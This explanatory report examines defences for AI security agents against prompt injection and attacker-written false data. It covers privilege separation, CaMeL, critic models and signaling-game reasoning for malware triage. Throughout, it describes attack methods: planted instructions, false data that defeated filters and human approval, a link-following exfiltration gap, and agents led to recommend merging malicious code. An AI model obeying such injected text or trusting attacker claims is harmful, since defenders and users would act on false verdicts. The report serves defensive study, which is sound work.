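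Privilege separation failed on one task, which told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Although the plan was fixed before the file was read, the file's author could still choose the action.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested defences against false data that an agent mistakes for something trustworthy, such as the name of a message's sender. In tests of GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, while false data succeeded about half the time.

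| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Unpredictable tags on the names of data fields | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 36.5% | 0% |

Without tracking, CaMeL's two-model split let 25.0% of the false-data attacks through. An attacker could succeed by supplying a wrong value, without changing the plan.

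The 0% for strict CaMeL is impressive, but a security team could not copy the setup directly. Choi, Kim and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to catch untrusted data that reaches the final answer. An office assistant can often answer without such data, but a malware analyst's verdict always depends on the malware, so the same policy would block every verdict unless it exempted the data being analyzed.

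Tracking is also easy to get wrong. CaMeL's normal setting stopped barely more false-data attacks than the split alone, because a bug dropped the "untrusted" mark when the quarantined model extracted a value. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak, in which a program reveals a secret through a step it skips. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when that step is skipped, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much.

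Some of the lost work may be unavoidable. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a different design that enforces similar policies. It completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require data to move in ways no secure policy would allow.

### Six patterns and a rule of thumb

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend narrower agents and describe six ways to build them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

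| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
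| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Any value the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's request, once the model has used it | Whatever the model produced before the removal |

The protection also depends on how much each permitted tool can do. If a plan allows an agent to search for files and move them, hostile text might get it to find confidential files and move them to a public folder, using only commands the plan permits.

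Microsoft's limit, which allows an agent only two of untrusted input, access to secrets and outside action, matches a rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta applies the rule to a single session and calls for a person or another reliable check to supervise any agent that needs all three. An agent can sometimes switch which two it has during a session, for example by browsing the web and then being disconnected before it opens internal files.

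An agent that handles break-ins tends to need all three, because it reads the intruder's files, searches the company's records and cuts off infected machines. Splitting it into one part that reads and another that acts seems to satisfy the rule, but the rule doesn't settle whether the reading part's verdict counts as untrustworthy input to the acting part. Under a strict interpretation it does, because the verdict is based on material the intruder wrote.

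### Later designs and products

AgentVisor treats the working agent as untrusted. For each tool call the agent proposes, a second model checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. This second model never receives the raw web page or email. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call, and the revised call runs without another check.

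Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, with an average loss of 1.45% in useful work. That loss is far smaller than CaMeL's. However, the attacks were all written by hand in advance, and six of the seven styles of planted text succeeded less than 4% of the time even on an agent with no defence, which left the defence little to improve. The checking model also receives each call's details and short summaries of earlier results, and hostile text can influence both.

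Fixed attacks have made other defences look better than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences that had nearly stopped the usual AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o-mini, using a model to rewrite the attacks after each failure. The rewritten attacks did better against all but one defence. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack now let through 28%. The exception was Progent, which restricts what the agent may do and does not try to recognise hostile text. This is good evidence for limiting actions, though the target was a small, old model.

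Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, has the agent write each step as a program, and a compiler rejects any program that uses a permission the agent doesn't hold. They say hostile text can still influence the agent, but TACIT stops it from causing a forbidden action.

Google uses a similar idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it, and Google Cloud describes it as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent may read and which it may click or type on, although the first version tracked a single list for both.

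A simpler limit in Claude's chat product was meant to let its web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, so that hostile text couldn't make the tool send out private data in a made-up address. Willison recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in July 2026. The tool also followed links on pages it had already opened, and Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links. A fixed rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it protects only against the routes its designers anticipated.

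### A malware sample and a machine to isolate

Suppose a company divides its malware triage in the same way. A reader model examines one suspicious file and has no tools. It may return only three fields:

- **Verdict:** harmless, suspicious or malicious.
- **Steals passwords:** yes or no.
- **Contacts an outside server:** yes or no.

A second component, the responder, never sees the file. It takes the affected computer's name from the original alert and isolates that computer from the network if the verdict is "malicious", or if the verdict is "suspicious" and both other answers are "yes". Ordinary software between the two components rejects any answer that isn't on the list and holds the case for a person to review.

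Even if text in the file takes over the reader completely, the reader can only choose one of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible reports, which amounts to less than four bits of information. It can't run a command because it has no tools, it can't get a different computer isolated because the computer's name comes from elsewhere, and it can't pass a persuasive message to the responder because no field has room for one.

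Seven of those twelve reports leave the infected computer on the network, and the intruder needs only one of them to keep access, even though every safeguard has worked.

The intruder might also want a false "malicious" verdict. If the file is on an important server, the responder would take the server offline, causing the outage the intruder wanted. The company can reduce that risk by requiring a person's approval before the responder isolates anything important, but this doesn't protect against a false "harmless" verdict.

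The design does protect judgement in one respect if the company starts a fresh reader for each file, because text in one file then can't affect the verdict on another. If a single model read fifty files in one session, a false claim in the first could affect its verdicts on the other forty-nine.

### Protecting actions and protecting judgement

Privilege separation limits which actions hostile text can cause, but the values in permitted fields can still be false. In office work, limiting actions is often most of the protection a user needs, because the worst outcomes are actions the agent takes, such as sending out a contract or paying a stranger. When it is unclear whether a policy allows an action, the system can refuse to act, and the user loses some time.

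In triage, doing nothing can be the worst outcome. An intruder with a foothold in a network wants the defender to close the alert and leave the machine connected. Neither is a forbidden action, so a policy that only blocks forbidden actions would not prevent this.

Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, and says its rule isn't enough to prevent it. That ranking is reasonable for a travel assistant, but not for an agent that analyzes malware, because its answer is all it produces.

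Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer a reassurance that also fails here. In one of their examples, an agent looks for invoices and sends them to the accounts department, using a separate model to decide whether each file is an invoice. A hostile file can trick that model into answering "yes", but they point out that the attacker gains little, because a real invoice would have got the same result. Similarly, a job applicant who fools a screening model could have sent in a better CV. But a malware author can't get the same benefit by submitting a harmless file, because a harmless file doesn't steal anything.

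The same limit applies to office tasks that depend on the truth of an outsider's text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, but the attacker has replaced the bill. Garby and colleagues built an agent that, with its checks on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded, both on this bill-paying task. The same attack had also succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' tests, and they considered it outside what CaMeL was meant to prevent.

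Their agent does well partly because its program can explicitly "endorse" an untrusted value, or declare it fit to act on. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the false bill but also couldn't pay a real one. A triage system has to endorse something in nearly every case, because a verdict that nobody may act on is useless. An explicit endorsement at least shows reviewers where the system began to trust the attacker's material, but separating privileges doesn't provide the evidence about the file needed to decide when that trust is justified.

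### Investigations are hard to plan

A fixed plan works for sorting single files, which all go through much the same steps, but not for investigating a break-in, where each discovery determines the next search. An odd login, for example, might lead to a stolen password, then to a second computer, then to a program that nobody has seen before.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that fixed plans work badly when the choice of command depends on earlier results. In their example of an agent that queries databases, the planning model can't see the results, so it can't judge whether it has enough data to answer. Investigators have to make that judgement constantly. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were already too quick to close investigations of real attacks when a search returned nothing.

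Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, since they normally look at each screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a workaround in which a trusted model plans for the likely screens in advance, since menus and forms are fairly predictable. In one comparison, the CaMeL-style agent had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. A version based on another design, Fides, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it consulted the planner again at every step with the full history. A fake cookie notice could still get the CaMeL-style agent to click in the wrong place.

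Break-ins are probably less predictable than menus, especially because the intruder decides what the investigator will find. The instructions are often vague too. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked much better when the user named no specific action and left the agent to do whatever the material called for. "Look into this alert" is a similar request. They also note that defences which limit actions need a clear statement of the agent's task.

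A team could compromise by planning in short stages. For example, a reader reports that a program contacted an outside server, without giving the planner the address. The planner then chooses from a list of approved searches, and ordinary software inserts the address. The intruder can still steer the investigation with false answers, but only towards approved searches. But the agent can't follow a lead that requires a search outside the list.

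Another compromise is to let an agent read widely but not change anything or communicate with the outside. This fits Meta's rule and suits much investigative work. Preventing outside communication is harder than it sounds, because looking up a suspicious web address can send information to whoever runs the site.

### Summaries reopen the channel

Analysts also want more than three fields, because new malware may do something that no list anticipated, and a verdict of "malicious" tells a colleague little. A free-text field would let the reader explain its verdict, but it can also carry hostile text to whatever reads it next. If that is a model acting as the responder, it is again exposed to words that the intruder influenced. Willison warned in 2023 that passing one model's output to another could also pass on the injection, which is why his privileged model receives only labels.

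The controller can send the explanation to an analyst's screen and keep it from the responder. This protects the responder, but the explanation can still mislead the analyst. In Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment, the summaries went wrong far more often than the labels did.

Choi, Kim and colleagues showed how false data can defeat human approval. In demonstrations on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, it led each agent to recommend merging a malicious code change without examining the code. All three asked the user to confirm before merging, but the reasons they displayed rested on the same false data, so the change looked safe. A user who opened the code separately could have caught the problem, but only by doing the review that the agent was supposed to do.

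## How much weight should a defender agent give to what the attacker wrote?

An attacker's text gives a defender agent evidence through both its content, which may be a lie, and its presence, which the agent can confirm for itself. For example, a software package might contain a comment with an assurance to any AI reader that the code is safe. The assurance may be false, but the comment's presence is grounds for suspicion, because most honest programmers have no reason to write one.

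An agent can therefore go wrong by believing the comment or by discarding it. In one test, SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, obeyed none of the older attacks but mentioned only about half of them, so its user would not have learned about the rest.

### Free claims of innocence

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who must choose an action after getting the sender's message, and found that messages can carry more information when the two want similar outcomes. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, a message should not change the receiver's mind at all if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or if the sender wants the same response from the receiver whatever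 the truth is.

Honest and malicious package authors both want a scanner to pass their code, so both have a reason to describe it as safe. The description is therefore no evidence of whether the code is safe, even though most such descriptions are true.

As an invented example, suppose a registry receives 10,000 packages, 200 (2%) of them malicious, and 30% of both the malicious and the harmless packages include a claim that the code is safe. The scanner then sees the claim in 60 malicious packages and 2,940 harmless ones. Of these 3,000 packages, 60 are malicious, which is still 2%.

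This result assumes that the reader thinks about the sender's motives, which language models often fail to do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, and supplied notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others gave a false alarm that an existing check was missing. False assurances reduced the share of real vulnerabilities the models caught by up to 19 percentage points, compared with accurate notes on the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

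The models discounted accusations more readily than reassurances. A triage agent needs to do the opposite, since an attacker usually wants to reassure it. However, Liu and Gao's notes seemed to come from a trusted tool, and a model might give less weight to a stranger's comment. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tested the descriptions attached to proposed code changes, which a stranger can write, and found that careful wording could get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers. But Liu and Gao also cite a benchmark of 100 samples in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the text, but none of these results gives an agent a reason to count a claim that anyone could make in a package's favour.

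### Evidence that costs something to fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and disclosures that the receiver can verify at the other. With verifiable disclosures, the sender may keep quiet but cannot lie. Most of the evidence about a package falls between the two, because it is harder to fake than a comment but can still be faked.

| Evidence that a package is harmless | What a malicious author must do to fake it |
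|---|---|
| A comment to that effect | Type it |
| A long history and many downloads | Wait |
| A trusted publisher's digital signature | Steal the publisher's signing key |
| No harmful behaviour in a test run | Recognise the test, or delay the harm |
| No suspicious connections in the company's network records | Disguise the stolen data as normal traffic, or give up stealing it |

A program's behavior when it runs is strong evidence because its author can't easily fake it without giving up some of what the program is meant to do. A password stealer has to read the passwords and send them somewhere at some point. But a program can hide its malicious behavior while someone is watching, and even the crude Skynet sample checked for signs that it was on an analyst's test machine.

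A clean test run is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of malicious packages and 99.9% of harmless ones do nothing suspicious during a test. Of the 10,000 packages, 80 malicious and about 9,790 harmless ones pass. Passing lowers the chance that a package is malicious from 2% to 0.8%, which is a real improvement but doesn't show that the package is safe.

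### What the presence of hostile text reveals

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector to the cheap-talk model. The detector sometimes raises an alarm when the sender lies, and sometimes when the sender is honest. If honest and deceptive senders send the same messages, the receiver should ignore the message and rely on the detector, using Bayes' rule. For a package that is either malicious (M) or harmless (H), and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

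P(M | E) = P(E | M) P(M) / [P(E | M) P(M) + P(E | H) P(H)]

Suppose text that tries to influence an AI analyst appears in 10% of malicious packages and 0.01% of harmless ones. In the invented registry, that is 20 malicious packages and about one harmless one, so finding the text raises the estimated probability that a package is malicious from 2% to about 95%. If the text appears in 0.5% of harmless packages instead, 49 harmless packages contain it and the estimate is about 29%.

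The answer depends heavily on how often harmless packages contain such text, and nobody has published that rate. Harmless cases exist because researchers publish samples to test scanners, documentation for security tools quotes attacks, and defenders plant hostile text in decoys. When Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for telltale phrases, only about half of their 31,206 matches were meant to instruct an AI. Many of the others came from tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection.

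The result also depends on what the scanner counts as suspicious. A package that contains an AI assistant will include instructions for a model, and many projects now keep a file of guidance for coding agents. If the scanner counts all of that, the share of harmless packages it flags could be far above 0.5%. It should instead look for text written to influence a security verdict, which is much rarer in harmless code.

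Even a 29% chance that a package is malicious is more than 14 times the starting estimate and easily justifies a closer look. Some suspicion should also remain after a clean test run. If the 69 packages with hostile text go through the test described above, and the text has no bearing on how they behave there, 8 malicious and 49 harmless ones pass. A package that passes therefore still has a 14% chance of being malicious.

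The absence of hostile text is almost no evidence that a package is safe. Removing the packages that contain it lowers the estimated chance that any remaining package is malicious from 2% to about 1.8%, because 90% of the malicious packages never had any. Pawlick and colleagues found that a deceptive sender sometimes benefits from a more accurate detector, plausibly because the receiver then trusts the sender more when the detector raises no alarm. An agent that is good at spotting manipulation could likewise place too much trust in a well-written backdoor that contains no hostile text.

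Malware authors will also adapt, because they have a reason to leave such text out if scanners treat it as incriminating. The 10% will then fall. Defenders will have this evidence less often, but they lose little because fewer files will contain attempts to manipulate their agents.

### Never take instructions from evidence

An attacker has no authority over the defender's agent, so the agent should treat an order in a malware sample only as information about the sample. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the party whose text it reads, a similar principle that comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading log entries written by an intruder would then have only the access that the company would allow the intruder.

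Analysts sometimes need to do what a file describes. A malicious program may run only with a particular option, which its help text explains, and a library may need its own script to build. The planted files in Friendly Fire exploited this need. An agent can treat the help text as a claim about how the program works and propose a test of it. The operator's rules, not anything in the file, should determine whether to run the test and on which machine.

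Telling the model to follow this principle is not enough. Liu and Gao tested several wordings of the audit instructions. The best one presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify and raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but it did not repeat that gain on new ones. Interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The software around the model has to enforce the limits, as in the designs that separate reading from acting.

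Forbidding an agent to follow instructions in the material it studies also doesn't protect it from false statements there, such as Gaslight's fake error messages. The agent should rely only on the harness for information about its own session.

### Record a refusal as no result

A refusal or an aborted run is evidence about the model and its filters, not about the file. The harness should record the case as unfinished, even if a search of the partial answer finds nothing alarming, because a filter may have cut the answer off too early, as happened in JFrog's tests.

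*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, also recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. The Directorate's separate guide for security teams (2026) advises them to test how their work would continue if an AI tool failed or an attacker compromised it.

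An attacker could use this to create work by publishing 500 packages that all provoke refusals. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 83 hours to review them. The problem is manageable for packages because software can group near-identical copies, run conventional scans and hold the rest until someone has time. Programmers wait longer for new packages, but nothing dangerous gets through.

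Alerts are harder because an intruder can keep working while an unfinished alert sits in a queue. If a model refuses to process an alert, another model or a set of fixed rules should probably check it immediately, and a team without either may be better off sending it straight to a person. The joint guidance also recommends "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. That is sensible for writing summaries, but a triage agent that can no longer analyse files should not be able to clear them.

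### Treat attempted manipulation as a finding

Hostile text belongs in the case record whether or not it worked. The joint guidance advises teams to prioritize incidents that triggered a guardrail. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed tool calls may reveal an attempt early. He also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

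An attacker can exploit this rule to frame someone. Anyone can comment on a public project or send a request that a web server will log. If one hostile sentence were enough to treat the whole artifact as malicious, a stranger could get a legitimate project blocked by adding that sentence to a bug report.

When a defender agent reports hostile text, it has to include who could have written it, because that is what a colleague most needs to know. Text in a package's code usually comes from the maintainers or someone who has taken over their account, and both possibilities are serious. Text in a web log comes from a visitor, so it is evidence against the visitor but little evidence about the server. Text in a bug report could come from anybody.

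### Clear nothing on the attacker's word alone

A defender agent should base any verdict of "harmless" on at least one source that the attacker could not have written. For a supposedly authorised break-in test, that source could be the company's schedule of tests. If a comment describes a program as a backup tool, the agent should examine what the program does.

The joint guidance recommends checking the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. That advice should be stricter and count two sources as separate only if the attacker could not have written both, because Santos-Grueiro's experiment showed that several analysis tools may all repeat one statement by the malware's author.

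Liu and Gao provide the best direct support for checking claims separately. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, a model checked each note against the code in a separate call, and the auditing model then saw which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it under true notes. For a different model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. An attacker may have written the code as well, but the computer runs the code and skips the comments. The attacker can therefore write anything in the comments, but the malware won't work unless its code does something harmful.

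Taken literally, the rule could leave the defender unable to decide on many packages. Everything in a new package from an unknown author came from that author, and there may be no signature or history to check. The defender can still create independent evidence by running the package on its own test machine and recording the results from outside. A clean run leaves some risk, so the company has to decide how much it will accept for each use, and it can set a stricter standard for a payment system than for a programmer's hobby project.

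The source must also still be out of the intruder's reach. An intruder with administrator access can rewrite a computer's own logs, so records held on another machine are better. The joint guidance also recommends preventing agents from writing to logs, which helps if an intruder has taken control of the agent.

### Keep the origin with each statement

A triage agent often passes a summary to another agent or to an analyst. If it shortens "a comment in the program describes it as a backup tool" to "the program is a backup tool", the next reader will take the attacker's claim for the triage agent's own conclusion.

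The joint guidance calls for agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from. In a July statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that an organisation's layers of protection should cover data sources and messages between agents.

Labels may not change how a model treats the text they mark. Ye and colleagues found that a model inferred who wrote a passage mainly from its style, and Liu and Gao found no dependable benefit from relabelling assurances. Labels are more useful if ordinary software can act on them. Each statement could link to the record behind it, and the software could look up who was able to write that record. It would then keep a case open if only attacker-written content supported closing it, however convincing the summary. It would treat any statement without a link as the attacker's.

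This does not catch every error. A model may link a false conclusion to a genuine network record, and the software would accept the source, so someone still has to check a sample of the links.

### Should an agent be making these decisions at all?

The official guidance is less consistent on this question. The joint guidance says organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Alert triage doesn't fit that description, because an agent could wrongly close an alert about a real intrusion. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate's guide for security teams, dated only weeks later (27 May), describes a triage platform that users come to trust to suppress false alarms and pick out the alerts that matter.

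The two documents are compatible if the agent only sorts the queue and people close the alerts. But with thousands of alerts a day, nobody will read the bottom of the queue, so ranking an alert low has much the same effect as closing it. The guide calls for safeguards when AI systems take in logs and other artifacts, human approval of high-impact actions, and checking AI output against evidence before acting on it. It does not say whether dismissing an alert counts as an action, so a team following this advice would be safer to assume that it does.

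### What would be lost by ignoring the text?

The simplest defence would be to remove everything an attacker wrote in ordinary language before an agent sees it. That may be a good choice for some narrow jobs, such as checking what a program's code does, but an investigator would lose too much information.

The payment address in a ransom note is probably genuine, because the intruder and a victim who decides to pay both need it to work. Police may be able to trace it. A claim to have stolen the company's files is less reliable, because an intruder would gain from making it whether or not it was true. A sample of the files is much better evidence. A promise to delete the files after payment is nearly worthless, since the victim has no way to check.

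Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants a sale but doesn't care which of two products the buyer chooses. The buyer can believe the seller about which product is better, though not about whether to buy at all. An intruder may likewise have no reason to lie about some details, such as which tool encrypted the files.

Criminals' chat logs can be even more informative, because the people in them were mostly writing to partners who shared their goals. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests giving such messages more weight than a note addressed to the victim, unless the writers expected an outsider to read them. Programmers' comments to their colleagues should be treated similarly. Even here, an agent should be careful with anything that points to a culprit, because a name or signature is easy to copy. For example, the TeamPCP label in the poisoned Trivy releases could not by itself show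 who made them.

A defender agent can collect evidence from an attacker's text without accepting the attacker's account of what happened. It can record that a note contains a certain payment address, that a comment is in a certain language, or that a phrase also appeared in an earlier attack. Another investigator can check each of these observations.
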